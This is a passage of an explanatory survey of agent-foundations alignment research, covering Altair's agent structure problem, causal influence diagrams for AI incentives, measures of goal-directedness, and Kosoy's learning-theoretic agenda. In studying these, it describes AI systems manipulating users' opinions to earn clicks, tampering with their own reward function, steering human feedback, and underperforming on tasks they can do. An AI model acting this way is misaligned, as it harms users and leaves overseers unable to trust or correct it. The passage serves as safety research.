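A lookup table can pass any such filter. If the table lists the action the learning controller takes for every possible history, it gets exactly the same score as the controller in every climate, so no performance threshold can keep the controller and exclude the table.

But the table is enormous. Suppose the controller receives two bits each morning, one for whether it is cloudy and one for whether it rained the day before. There are 4 possible histories on the first morning, 16 on the second and 4<sup>*t*</sup> on day *t*. Each needs its own row with at least one bit for the action:

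| Days covered | Rows in the table |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1,364 |
| 6 | 5,460 |
| 10 | 1,398,100 |
| 30 | about 1.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| 100 | about 2.1 × 10<sup>60</sup> |

The learner only has to count how often rain follows each kind of morning and compare two averages. If its program takes 2,000 bits, the table is longer than that by the sixth day. Altair therefore proposes discarding every policy whose description is longer than *n* bits, with *n* large enough to allow a real agent. Full tables exceed any fixed limit once the running time is long enough. A short program could still compute a table and then look up its answers, but it would have to contain the procedure that computes the table.

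A limit on length is reasonable for neural networks. A network with a trillion 16-bit parameters could store a full lookup table for only 42 steps, even if each observation and action were a single bit.

The size argument is much older than the agent structure problem. Matthew Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, used it against researchers who wanted robots to look up every action in advance instead of planning. A robot with *n* on/off sensors can face 2<sup>*n*</sup> situations. With 20 sensors and a single yes-or-no action, there are 2<sup>1,048,576</sup> possible plans. By his formula, circuits with a thousand gates can implement at most about 2<sup>24,000</sup> of them. So almost all plans have no short description. Ginsberg saw that this might seem to rule out planning programs too, since they also run on circuits. His answer depended partly on the environment being predictable.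 The same must hold for Altair's filter, because a short policy can do well only if the environments have regularities it can exploit.

Altair also suggests removing tables by adding environments. A finite table has no rows for situations its maker didn't anticipate, while an agent may be able to work out what to do. Interpolating between stored rows might fix this, but *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) points out that interpolation can fail when features of the environment interact in unexpected ways.

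Neither filter clearly removes a large collection of simple tricks. *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, argues that the large language models of the time were roughly such collections, with a huge number of short routines that could feed into each other. This would explain how they could be so capable without apparent agent structure. The post's main evidence is that the models often seemed to try one strategy after another without learning much from the details of each failure. Commenters objected that people rely on shallow habits too, and that shallow steps can add up to real reasoning. The post concedes that long chains of reasoning might make its theory moot. It also infers a lack of internal structure largely from behavior, and nobody has yet shown when such inferences are valid.

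### The missing definitions

If the filters work, Altair hopes to get a guarantee. He imagines a function, struct, that gives each policy a degree of agent structure between 0 and 1. An ideal agent gets 1, and a lookup table perhaps gets 0. He also replaces the threshold *r* with δ, the gap between a policy's performance and ideal performance, because raising *r* indefinitely would eventually eliminate every policy. The aim is to find a function ε such that every policy π with a description of at most *n* bits that comes within δ of ideal performance by time *t* satisfies

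$$\text{struct}(\pi)\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon(t,\delta,n)$$

For a neural network, this would mean that we could calculate the minimum degree of agent structure it must have from its size, how long it had run and how well it had performed. If ε were 0.3, that minimum would be 0.7, on a scale where 1 is a full agent.

The inequality is trivially true if ε is always 1, since it then requires only that the degree of structure be at least 0. Altair hopes that ε shrinks toward 0 as the running time grows and the performance gap closes. (His formula has δ going to infinity, apparently a mistake carried over from *r*.) He acknowledges that ε may not shrink this way, because some policies might perform perfectly in the limit with no agent structure.

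As Altair himself says, this is not a theorem or even a conjecture. He hasn't defined most of the objects in it, so it isn't definite enough to be true or false. The biggest gap is the function struct. His working hypothesis is that an agent consists of a world model, a planning module and a representation of its values, but he doesn't define these mathematically or explain how to measure partial structure. For example, a controller that calculates average scores on weekdays and follows two fixed rules at weekends might count as a full agent, since it has all the parts, or as five sevenths of one. The choice of measure could change whether the theorem is true.

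Altair's research group, Dovetail, later added a boundary, input channels and output channels to the list of parts. Its page *Agent* suggests first defining an ideal agent and then describing other agents by their distance from it, but gives no formula for the distance.

Altair also lists theorems that would be easier to state, including one that well-performing policies contain a model of their particular environment. Researchers have since proved results of roughly this form, such as those in *General agents contain world models* (2025), but a world model is only one of the parts he wants.

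### What an answer would be worth

Altair would find a disproof of the claim just as exciting as a proof. According to Dovetail's *Agent structure problem*, if the claim is true, developers could get a lower bound on how agentic a system is from its performance alone, which they already measure during training. If it is false, some systems can perform reliably across many environments without being agents. Dovetail thinks that such systems would be less dangerous and that understanding them could weaken the incentive to build agents.

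The case for a disproof assumes that agent structure is a major source of the danger. Flint's virus and hacking script challenge that assumption, since they could do enormous damage without any planning of their own. A disproof would also need to be constructive to be of much practical use. Knowing that capable non-agent programs exist isn't enough to build one, or to check that a trained network is one.

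A proof might also settle what researchers should mean by an agent. Altair hopes to follow the example of Claude Shannon, who derived his measure of information from a few intuitive axioms, such as that splitting a choice into two successive choices leaves the total uncertainty unchanged. Only one formula satisfies all the axioms, apart from the choice of unit, and people found this a compelling reason to adopt it. Altair hopes that an equally intuitive criterion of robust performance will imply one particular structure, which would give the field a strong reason to define agents by that structure.

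The comparison is encouraging but incomplete. Shannon wrote that his theory didn't need the axioms, and that the real justification of his definitions lay in their implications. His formula gives the limit on how far anyone can compress a message. A definition of agent structure would likewise have to prove useful, for example by predicting how a network will behave in untested situations.

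## Causal influence diagrams as a common language

Developers usually know what a trained network observes, what it controls and what its training rewards, though it is hard to tell whether the network plans. A causal influence diagram shows this information graphically, and researchers can use it to work out what the system could gain by knowing or changing each part of its surroundings. Tom Everitt developed the framework with colleagues at DeepMind and several universities. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists their Causal Incentives Working Group among Google DeepMind's safety teams.

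Decision analysts had long used influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) instead used them to predict how a machine learning system will behave if it optimizes a known objective.

### Nodes, arrows and paths

The diagram is a graph without cycles, and it has three types of node:

- Circles are chance nodes, the parts of the environment that the agent doesn't set directly.
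- Squares are decision nodes, the agent's choices.
- Diamonds are utility nodes. The agent tries to maximize their expected sum, and no arrows leave them.

An arrow into a circle or a diamond means direct causal influence. An arrow into a square is an information link, which means the agent knows the value of the variable the arrow starts from when it chooses.

In the garden, air pressure affects the sky, the sky affects rain, and rain affects soil moisture. The valve also affects soil moisture. The owner's score depends on soil moisture and on the valve, because water costs money. One information link runs from the sky to the valve.

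*Agent Incentives* defines four concepts and gives each a test that uses only the graph:

| Concept | Question | Graphical test | Garden nodes that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Would the agent do better if it knew X before choosing? | With an information link from X, X says something about the utility that the other observations don't | Sky, rain |
| Response incentive | Does every best policy react to changes in X? | Once useless information links are gone, arrows lead from X to the decision | Air pressure, sky |
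| Value of control | Would the agent do better if it could set X? | Once useless information links are gone, arrows lead from X to the utility | Air pressure, sky, rain, soil moisture |
| Instrumental control incentive | Would the agent use its decision to influence X? | Arrows lead from the decision through X to the utility | Soil moisture |

The first test applies only to variables that the decision doesn't affect. It relies on d-separation, a standard way to read off a causal graph whether one variable can carry information about another once certain others are known. A known variable blocks a chain of arrows that passes through it, and a known cause blocks the connection between its effects. Learning a common effect, by contrast, connects its causes. If Pa<sup>D</sup> is everything the agent observes, including X, and U<sup>D</sup> is the utility downstream of the decision D, then X passes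 when it is not d-separated from the utility:

$$X \not\perp U^D \mid (\mathrm{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\}$$

An information link is useless if its source fails this test.

With the owner's scores, a controller that sees the sky averages 7.2 points a day. Knowing in advance whether it will rain would raise the average to 8.8, so that information is worth 1.6 points. Knowing the air pressure adds nothing once the controller has seen the sky, although its choice still depends on the pressure indirectly. If the controller could make it rain every day, it would average 10. But no arrow leads from the valve to the rain, so the controller has no incentive to use the valve to make it rain. Decision analysts already had the concept of value of control, but Everitt and his colleagues needed another one for this reason.

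If a variable fails one of these tests, no probabilities and utilities that fit the graph can produce the incentive. Passing shows only that some would, and the real ones may not be among them. The proofs cover diagrams with a single decision, though that decision can be the choice of a whole policy.

The response incentive also has a use in fairness research. In one example from *Agent Incentives*, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the student's grades, but gender doesn't affect grades. Every optimal predictor then responds to race, meaning a student would have received a different prediction had they been of another race. It doesn't respond to gender. Removing the high school from the predictor's inputs removes the incentive, but race then gains value of information, so the predictor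 would use any other input that revealed it.

### How a recommender gains by changing opinions

The main safety example is a system that uses a model of a user's original opinions to choose which posts to show them, and earns reward for clicks. The posts influence the user's later opinions, and the clicks depend on both the posts and those opinions. The important path is therefore posts → later opinions → clicks.

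Suppose the system can show cooking posts, which leave the user's opinions alone, or angry political posts, which make the user angrier. The clicks per hundred posts might be:

| | User with original opinions | User made angry |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking posts | 30 | 25 |
| Political posts | 20 | 45 |

The system can get 30 clicks with cooking posts or 45 with political ones, so it shows the political ones. They pay only because they change the user. The formal definition of an instrumental control incentive isolates this effect. It asks what would happen if the system's actual choice stayed the same but the variable X took the value it would have had under some other decision *d*. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy π\*,

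$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{Pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{Pa}^D]$$

Here X is the user's later opinions and *d* is showing cooking posts. The left side is 20 clicks, which is what political posts get from a user who never became angry, and the right side is 45 clicks. The system would also gain from choosing the user's original opinions, but the diagram has no path from the posts to those opinions.

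Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead, using a separately trained model of the original user. The posts and the user model then determine the reward, and the diagram no longer has a path from the user's later opinions to the reward. In the example, the system predicts 30 clicks for cooking posts and 20 for the alternative, so it shows cooking posts. It still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it looks for posts the user would like.

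The redesigned system might still change the user's opinions as a side effect, which the definition deliberately ignores. The click model must also predict what the original user would click. If the developers train it on records of people who had already read a stream of political posts, it may predict 45 clicks for those posts, and the system will still show them. Everitt and his colleagues suggest training the model to predict clicks on posts shown one at a time, but the diagram does not show which way it was trained.

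### Rival safety proposals in one notation

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) is the most direct attempt to use the diagrams as a common language. It uses them to represent prominent proposals for building safe AI, which their inventors had described in different terms.

Two of the proposals have an agent learn what a person wants while it acts. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person knows the reward and the agent infers it from what the person does. In reward modeling, the person's feedback trains a model that supplies the reward. The diagram for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning has an arrow directly from the person's preferences to the reward, while in the reward modeling diagram that path goes through the feedback. The agent's actions affect the feedback, so the reward modeling diagram also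 has a path from actions through feedback to later rewards. By the test for instrumental control, a reward-modeling agent may therefore gain by influencing the feedback. In the diagram for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent's actions cannot change how the reward depends on the state of the world.

The notation also shows that some problems have the same causal structure. Suppose a trusted system predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week. Investors panic, the company fails, and the system earns full reward for accuracy. In the diagram, a path runs from the prediction through the world to the reward, just as the recommender's path runs through the user. A proposed fix, the counterfactual oracle, rewards the system for being right about a world in which nobody reads the prediction. The diagram then has two copies of the world, and the prediction can affect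 only the copy that doesn't determine the reward.

Something similar happens when an agent can tamper with its own reward function. Everitt and his colleagues gave the function its own node, which exposed a path from the agent's actions through that node to future reward. One solution is to have the agent simulate possible futures and score them all with its current reward function.

Some proposals fitted less well. Eric Drexler's comprehensive AI services would replace a single powerful agent with a large collection of narrow services. The 2019 paper draws each service as an agent but concedes that the overall system doesn't naturally fit this view.

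The notation can also miss the feature that makes a proposal safe. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) diagrams an agent with a safety layer, then notes that the same diagram perfectly describes the agent without that layer. A follow-up, *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), reports that indifference methods, a family of proposals, were much harder to draw than expected. Its solution sometimes uses two diagrams for one agent. Once three separate safety mechanisms were drawn, though, they were easy to combine in one agent.

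### Finding agents by experiment

A diagram can represent several agents by giving each its own color. In the 2019 diagram of AI debate, for example, two systems take turns making statements, and each is rewarded if it persuades a human judge. Because the best choice for one agent depends on what the others do, researchers look for an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own.

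*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes another extension, the mechanised graph. It gives each variable a second node, its mechanism, which specifies how the variable depends on its causes. For example, the mechanism of rain is the probability of rain under each kind of sky, and the mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy. An arrow from one mechanism to another means that changing the first changes the second.

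"Discovering Agents" shows how to work out from experiments which variables are decisions and which are goals. In its simplest example, a mouse stands on the middle of three icy squares. It moves in the direction it chooses 75 percent of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

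If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, it will start going left. It will also change direction if they make the ice so slippery that it usually slips. So the mouse's policy depends on both where the cheese is likely to be and how slippery the ice is. To find out which variable the mouse values for its own sake, the experimenters make its chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that its goal is the cheese and that its position was only a means of getting it.

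Kenton and his colleagues prove that a systematic version of this procedure recovers the correct diagram under several assumptions, including that the experimenters can change every mechanism and that every agent responds optimally. The procedure can fail when agents share a goal. For example, if a robot helps a person and both have the same utility, the procedure merges them into one agent.

The procedure relies on defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A thermostat isn't one either, because it would work the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But the thermostat together with its designers is an agent, since they would have built it differently for such a heater. Likewise, a policy that has finished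 training generally isn't an agent, but the training process is.

By this definition, the garden controller with two stored rules is not an agent unless we include its maker, while a controller that keeps learning what its valve does is an agent by itself. Including the maker, like Garrabrant's allowance for a system's history, is little help to an engineer inspecting a trained network. But Kenton and his colleagues consider it an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. The exclusion of frozen policies may also matter less for systems that adapt without retraining. A language model that changes its plan when told that a tool now works differently would seem to meet the definition.

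Mechanised graphs also show the problem with the redesigned recommender. If the click model comes from past data, a change in how posts sway users will change the predictions, and the system will learn to show different posts. The graph therefore has a path from how users react, through the prediction rule, to the system's policy. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as the system influencing users in a goal-directed way, although the ordinary diagram contains no such path. They conclude that the original tests are reliable only if no mechanism except a decision's has incoming arrows. This is a serious restriction because developers who learn a reward from data will often violate it.

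### Measuring goal-directedness

The causal definition gives only a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure, based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behavior.

For a single decision, the calculation starts with a family of imaginary agents that all pursue the same utility with different degrees of competence. Each chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(β × its expected utility), so β = 0 gives random behavior and larger values give more reliable success. The researchers find the member of the family, π<sub>β</sub>, that best predicts the real policy π and compare its predictions with random guessing among the *n* available actions:

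$$\text{goal-directedness}(\pi)=\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}^D)-\log\tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or right and goes toward it 80 percent of the time. The best predictive model is an agent that does the same. It assigns the mouse's moves an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behavior is just as unlikely to be an accident. The maximum grows with the number of decisions, so scores from different tasks aren't directly comparable.

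The researchers tested the measure in a small simulated grid where an agent walks to a goal while wind pushes it toward a cliff. As they made the agent's actions more random, its score fell toward zero. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four in each direction. The score with respect to the true reward fell, because doing well at an easier task is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. But when the algorithm could search for the utility function that best explained the behavior, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, which looked like strong pursuit of those squares in particular.

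Both garden controllers get the same score, since the measure depends only on behavior. MacDermott and his colleagues hope to apply it to a network's hidden states.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard (2025) reject the idea that any such score measures an objective property. They imagine a maze with no cheese, where wandering at random is as good a strategy as any, and say that every mouse then counts as equally directed toward cheese. That is true, but they all score 0, which seems right. A harder question is whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry. If these always go together in the experiment, its behavior can't distinguish them. MacDermott and his colleagues largely accept this point. They describe the score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and warn that a system may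 look aimless because nobody measured the variable its goal depends on.

Language models are difficult to score because any deterministic system is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, so measuring a model against the text it produces reveals little. Researchers would have to choose effects outside the text, such as changes to a company's files, and run other policies in the same environment for comparison. Everitt and other researchers took a different approach in 2025, which Rajcic and Søgaard briefly describe. Everitt's group first estimated a model's capabilities in controlled settings, then calculated the best behavior those capabilities allow. This let them assess how willing the model is to use its abilities on a task, separating lack of effort from lack of skill. For example, a model that can check a file reliably but stops after three files out of fifty would fall well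 short of what it could do.

### What the modeler has to supply

All of these methods need someone to choose the variables, and the incentive tests also need someone to draw the arrows. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues reply that many of the arrows follow from decisions the developers made. For example, the developers of a recommender know that clicks determine its reward because they set it up that way. But whether posts change people's opinions is an empirical question that the diagram can't answer.

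Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised a related problem in 2019. In a common design, a "critic" predicts the reward for each action and an "actor" follows its advice. If a diagram treats only the critic as an agent, the tests find no incentive to influence the world, although the whole system is clearly trying to do so. Kenton and his colleagues reply that their procedure finds two agents here, so the single-agent tests don't apply. A coarser diagram with one agent gives the expected answer. This explains the mistake but also confirms that the result depends on the diagram's level of detail. They acknowledge that whether a variable counts as a decision or a goal depends on which other variables the modeler includes. Their procedure finds the arrows between variables once the modeler has chosen them, and they can offer only advice on that choice.

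The incentive concepts also describe optimal policies rather than learned dispositions. A trained system may be far from optimal, or may have learned to pursue something that merely went along with reward during training. The researchers did intend to predict behavior, and *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) gives this as the reason for limiting control incentives to variables that the agent can influence. The 2019 translation acknowledges that a system's utility after training is "a kind of fiction", since the system no longer receives any reward, but argues that the system still acts as if it were optimizing the old reward. That is reasonable if training worked well and conditions haven't changed much. The tests also can't show how strong an incentive is, so they are most useful before training, for spotting objectives that reward the wrong thing.

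Finally, a square doesn't show how a system makes its decision, so a lookup table and a planner get the same one. Supporters of rival theories can therefore share the notation, but drawing a diagram can't settle what an agent is. The notation isn't completely neutral, because it assumes that each agent maximizes an expected sum of utilities. Wentworth's market, which has no single utility function, would have to be drawn as two traders. The group addresses what an agent is in work that goes beyond the notation, such as the causal definition and its later theorems on when capable agents must have learned a world model.

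## The learning-theoretic agenda as a complete program

A causal influence diagram can show what an agent would gain by changing its surroundings, but not how the agent learns about them or makes plans. Vanessa Kosoy wants to develop one mathematical theory of learning, planning and goals, and use it to design an aligned AI. Of the five programs, only hers extends from foundations to a proposed alignment method. The fullest account is her 2023 article, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*.

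### Why every part of agency matters

Kosoy wants alignment proofs to work like proofs in cryptography. A cryptographer can't prove that nobody will ever steal a bank's data, but she can often prove that anyone who breaks an encryption scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. The bank then knows which assumptions to check. Kosoy wants proofs of this kind to replace long chains of plausible steps, any of which might hide a mistake. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Petillo gives a simpler reason for precision, which is that informal arguments about what an AI would want tend to become clashes of intuition.

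She concentrates on agents because she expects both the danger and the solution to come from systems that build sophisticated models of the world and plan with them. People often ask her how some abstract subproblem bears on alignment, and she answers with a dilemma that applies to any aspect of agency we don't understand. If an AI lacks that aspect, it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other, unaligned AIs. If the AI has it, we don't know why or how, and the AI is probably unaligned, because alignment is a small target and a large effect we can't explain is likely to make us miss.

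The second half of the dilemma is weaker than the first. Engineers often control systems they only partly understand, and some aspects of agency may have little effect on an AI's goals. But the argument is why Kosoy is trying to solve the whole list of problems and not just the most urgent ones.

### Five gaps in AIXI

Kosoy builds that list by identifying five problems with AIXI, the ideal agent that weighs all computable environments by simplicity.

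AIXI assumes unlimited computation. Limiting the running time of its hypotheses usually gives an agent that a computer could run in principle but not in practice. Learning theorists have fast algorithms for environments with few states, but real environments have far too many states for them. Fifty garden beds that can each be dry, moist or waterlogged have 3<sup>50</sup> joint states, or about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Kosoy is looking for a "frugal universal prior", which would favor simple hypotheses, include realistic ones, and still let a computer find a good policy for each. She thinks this requires a new language that describes large environments as combinations of small parts. If the beds dry out independently, for example, the description should consist of fifty short rules instead of an enormous table.

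AIXI also lacks guarantees for any particular environment, though an agent only acts in one. Kosoy wants to prove that an agent's regret becomes small in every environment of some broad class. She sees humans as a hint that this is possible, since evolution selected our ancestors for gathering berries and escaping lions, yet we can design rockets. One obstacle is nonrealizability, in which the true environment isn't among the agent's hypotheses. This is hard to avoid when agents interact, because if Alice and Bob try to predict each other by simulation, neither ever finishes. Kosoy said in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that she and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, their theory of worst-case reasoning, to solve the problem of nonrealizability.

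AIXI can only value what it observes, but people care about things they never see, such as how many strangers have malaria. An agent could instead maximize the expected value of the unseen thing given its observations, but that expected value is an average over many possible worlds. For example, a controller that can't see root rot might expect a plant bed to be worth 5 points because it is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10. A guarantee about this average doesn't guarantee anything about the bed's actual value.

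AIXI looks for a short description of its own observations, while physicists look for short laws about particles and fields. An equation for the colors that reach someone's retina would be very complicated even if the underlying physics were simple.

Finally, AIXI models an ideal agent, but the theory has to cover people, evolved organisms and trained networks, which aren't ideal. An earlier measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter scores any policy by its expected reward over all computable environments. But the score depends heavily on an arbitrary choice of programming language, and someone has to specify the reward in advance.

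### Mistakes that no learner can undo

Suppose a garden controller has to connect its valve to one of two tanks on its first day. One tank contains water and the other weedkiller, and the controller can't tell them apart or switch later. Each day is worth +1 with water and −1 with weedkiller, the payoffs in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. The weedkiller is in tank A in one possible environment and in tank B in the other.

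If the controller chooses A with probability *p*, its expected regret is 2*p* points a day in the environment where A is the wrong choice and 2(1 − *p*) in the other. These add up to 2, so in at least one environment its expected regret is at least 1 point a day forever. Choosing by coin flip makes it exactly 1 in both. No amount of intelligence would help, because anything the controller learns comes too late to be useful.

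Kosoy calls such irreversible situations traps. She attributes this failure to the usual definition of a guarantee, since the agent made the best bet it could. Learning theorists usually rule out traps by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, but some actions, such as jumping off a cliff, can't be undone.

In 2018 Kosoy said she wanted to characterize classes of environments in which an agent learns enough to recognize a trap before reaching it. The two-tank example shows that some pairs of environments can't both belong to such a class. A critic objected that some learning algorithms pick a hypothesis at random, according to its probability, and act on it. If such an agent thought there was a 5 percent chance that nuclear war is beneficial, it might start a nuclear war 5 percent of the time. Kosoy replied that the agent would presumably discard or heavily discount that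 hypothesis before acting on it, because its initial policy, which leans toward peace, would lose value much faster if the hypothesis were true. She thought this argument could perhaps be formalized but didn't work it out.

One way to make progress is for the agent to start with actions it knows are safe. Taking them may reveal that other actions are safe too, so the agent can gradually widen its options. Kosoy would then compare the agent's performance with that of the best policy limited to actions the agent could discover to be safe. She had earlier proposed letting the agent hand control to a human adviser. The same critic objected that an adviser who doesn't understand nuclear reactors can't judge an AI's plan to build one. Kosoy suggested that the adviser and the AI each keep a diary of their reasoning, which the critic considered just another form of transparency.

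### The password game

An environment can be hard to learn even when every mistake is reversible. Suppose the valve stays locked until the controller enters a 20-bit password, one bit at a time. A wrong password just clears the keypad. The controller earns 1 point for every step with the valve unlocked and 0 otherwise. There are 1,048,576 possible passwords, so the controller needs about 524,000 tries on average, or about 10.5 million key presses. Each additional bit doubles the number of tries.

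By the usual measures, though, this environment is very simple. Its description consists of a few fixed rules and 20 bits for the password. Someone who knew the password could unlock the valve from any position within 39 presses. Kosoy would have liked to prove that regret is at most roughly

$$K^{\alpha}\,\tau^{\beta}\,T^{\delta},\qquad \delta<1$$

where *K* is the length of the environment's description, τ is the longest time it takes to get from one state to another, *T* is the number of steps, and the exponents are constants. With an *n*-bit password, both *K* and τ grow roughly in proportion to *n*. After 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps the controller has probably not found the password, so its regret is close to 2<sup>*n*</sup>. The formula would allow only some power of *n* times 2<sup>δ*n*</sup>, which is much smaller when *n* is large. So no such guarantee is possible.

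Kosoy proposes fixing this by separating the structured information in an environment from the random information. The rules of the keypad have structure that a clever learner can exploit, but the password is random, so the only way to find it is to try every combination. A suitable guarantee would require the learner to learn the structure quickly, but not the random information. She has suggested a formula for this guarantee, using an existing measure of how much structure a string contains, but hasn't proved it.

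### Agents that experiment on programs

An agent that can't learn to avoid a trap can still make the best choice given its beliefs. But finding that choice is NP-hard even with a few simple hypotheses about the world, so probably no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Kosoy's main idea for dealing with this is a metacognitive agent, which has, besides its sensors and actuators, an internal interface that lets it run programs and see their outputs. It forms beliefs about programs it hasn't run, just as it forms beliefs about whether it will rain tomorrow, and chooses which ones to run.

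In a later sketch, Kosoy applied this to traps. The agent starts with a range of possible environments that it can simulate but can't plan for optimally. It runs many simulated histories and looks for simpler rules that describe them. A garden controller might find that opening the valve for less than an hour does no lasting damage in any simulated garden. One learning algorithm would discover such rules, and it can explore freely because its mistakes happen only in simulation. Another would use the rules to act in the real garden.

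Simulation helps with the part of the problem that comes from limited computing power, but it won't reveal which tank contains the weedkiller. For the rest of the problem, Kosoy settles for what she calls opportunism, which means the agent should find and exploit any useful regularity of the right kind in its current beliefs. She also has to assume that running programs is mostly harmless, though she acknowledges exceptions, such as code that takes advantage of a hardware flaw.

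The closest earlier work is logical induction, a method due to Scott Garrabrant and colleagues for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Kosoy thinks it may have a role in her framework but finds four things missing:

- Its guarantees are about having good beliefs, not about achieving goals.
- They apply only in the limit, with no useful estimate of how long learning takes. The method learns from a fixed sequence of theorems, while a metacognitive agent chooses what to investigate.
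- It doesn't take the cost of computation into account.
- It doesn't use what it has learned to improve its own way of learning.

This comparison is somewhat unfair, since logical induction is a complete algorithm with a proof, while metacognitive agents are still partly a list of desired properties. Kosoy has since formally defined an agent that improves its own learning, but in her later review of the 2023 article she wrote that the framework still needed in-depth analysis. The two approaches may also be compatible, because Appel has found important connections between a version of logical induction and new infra-Bayesian regret bounds.

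### Measuring how much of a policy is agency

An AI that is supposed to learn what people want must first recognize them as agents with goals. This is difficult because every policy is optimal for at least one utility function, such as one that rewards following exactly that policy. By this standard, even a rock is a perfect agent. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have argued on similar grounds that nobody can infer utilities from behavior alone.

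Kosoy disagrees, and her algorithmic descriptive agency measure (ADAM) is meant to rule out contrived explanations. It searches for a utility function and a prior that take few bits to describe, but for which any program that does as well as the actual policy must be long. Suppose a garden controller's program takes 1,000 bits, and it takes 100 bits to explain the controller as trying to keep the plants healthy, given some simple beliefs about weather. If no program shorter than 900 bits does as well by that explanation's standard, the controller's score is at least 900 − 100 = 800. The explanation that the controller wants to do exactly what it does takes about as many bits as the program itself, so it gives a score of about 0.

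Unlike most measures, this one may miss some of the strongest agents. A commenter on the 2023 article pointed out that a program that plans by brute force can be very short, and a policy can't score higher than its own length. Kosoy agreed that this was important and considers the present version a toy model. A more realistic version would count computing time as well as length.

Kosoy had also conjectured that an ideal agent's behavior essentially determines its utility function. Another commenter pointed out that this can't be right as stated, because if an agent never takes some action, we can change the utility of everything that would follow from it, within limits, without changing what the agent does. Kosoy conceded the point and suggested ways to weaken the conjecture.

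### Physicalist Superimitation

A system that imitates a chess player will copy her blunders. A superimitator would work out that she is trying to win and then play better than she does. Kosoy's proposed alignment method, Physicalist Superimitation, applies this idea to everything a person values. (She later renamed it Computational Superimitation.)

The method depends on a theory that removes AIXI's privileged viewpoint. In Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, each of the agent's hypotheses describes physical states and the results of computations together. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines which programs the universe is running. Since an agent is a kind of program, an AI could use the transform to find itself and other agents in a hypothesis without assuming that its own observations are special.

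The AI would then go through the following steps:

1. For each hypothesis about the universe, it works out which programs are running and uses ADAM to decide which of them are agents.
2. It identifies its user by cause and effect. Suppose it starts up in a room with one person, who reads its terminal while it watches her through a camera. At that point it has a shorter and tighter causal loop with her than with any other agent.
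3. If a hypothesis contains no such user, or more than one, the AI discards it.
4. It infers the user's utility function from her program. The program also determines how she would act in situations that never arise, which the camera can't show.
5. It chooses the policy with the highest expected utility over the remaining hypotheses, using the utility function of the user in each one.

For example, suppose the AI assigns a 60 percent chance to its user wanting healthy plants and a 40 percent chance to the user wanting low water bills. Watering generously has a utility of 0.8 under the first hypothesis and 0.2 under the second, while watering sparingly has utilities of 0.5 and 0.7. The expected utility is 0.56 for watering generously and 0.58 for watering sparingly, so the AI waters sparingly. But utilities have no natural unit, so doubling the numbers under the first hypothesis would represent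 the same preferences and yet reverse the decision.

Kosoy suggests adding a round of bargaining, in which the possible users look for a policy that improves on the one from step 5. The AI would choose the policy that maximizes the product of their gains. She suggests this because it allows mutually beneficial trades between possible users. It also makes the bargaining independent of the units, though its starting policy still depends on them.

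These steps specify what the AI should optimize, but not how. Going through every hypothesis is impossible in practice, but Kosoy hopes that a feasible algorithm can approximate the result, as some learning algorithms approximate the best policy without tracking every possibility.

### Safeguards and conjectures

The AI imitates only the user as she was before it began to influence her. It therefore gains nothing by making her easier to satisfy, unlike the recommender that makes its users angry to get more clicks.

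Another danger is that the AI might decide it is probably in a simulation and start acting to please the simulators. An AI that gives its own viewpoint a privileged role might reason this way because powerful agents are worth deceiving. Kosoy's defense is physicalism. To simulate the AI's surroundings, the simulators also have to simulate the user. If the user is a physicalist too, she should consider it about as likely as the AI does that she is in that simulation. The AI might still believe in the simulators, but only if she would too, given the same evidence.

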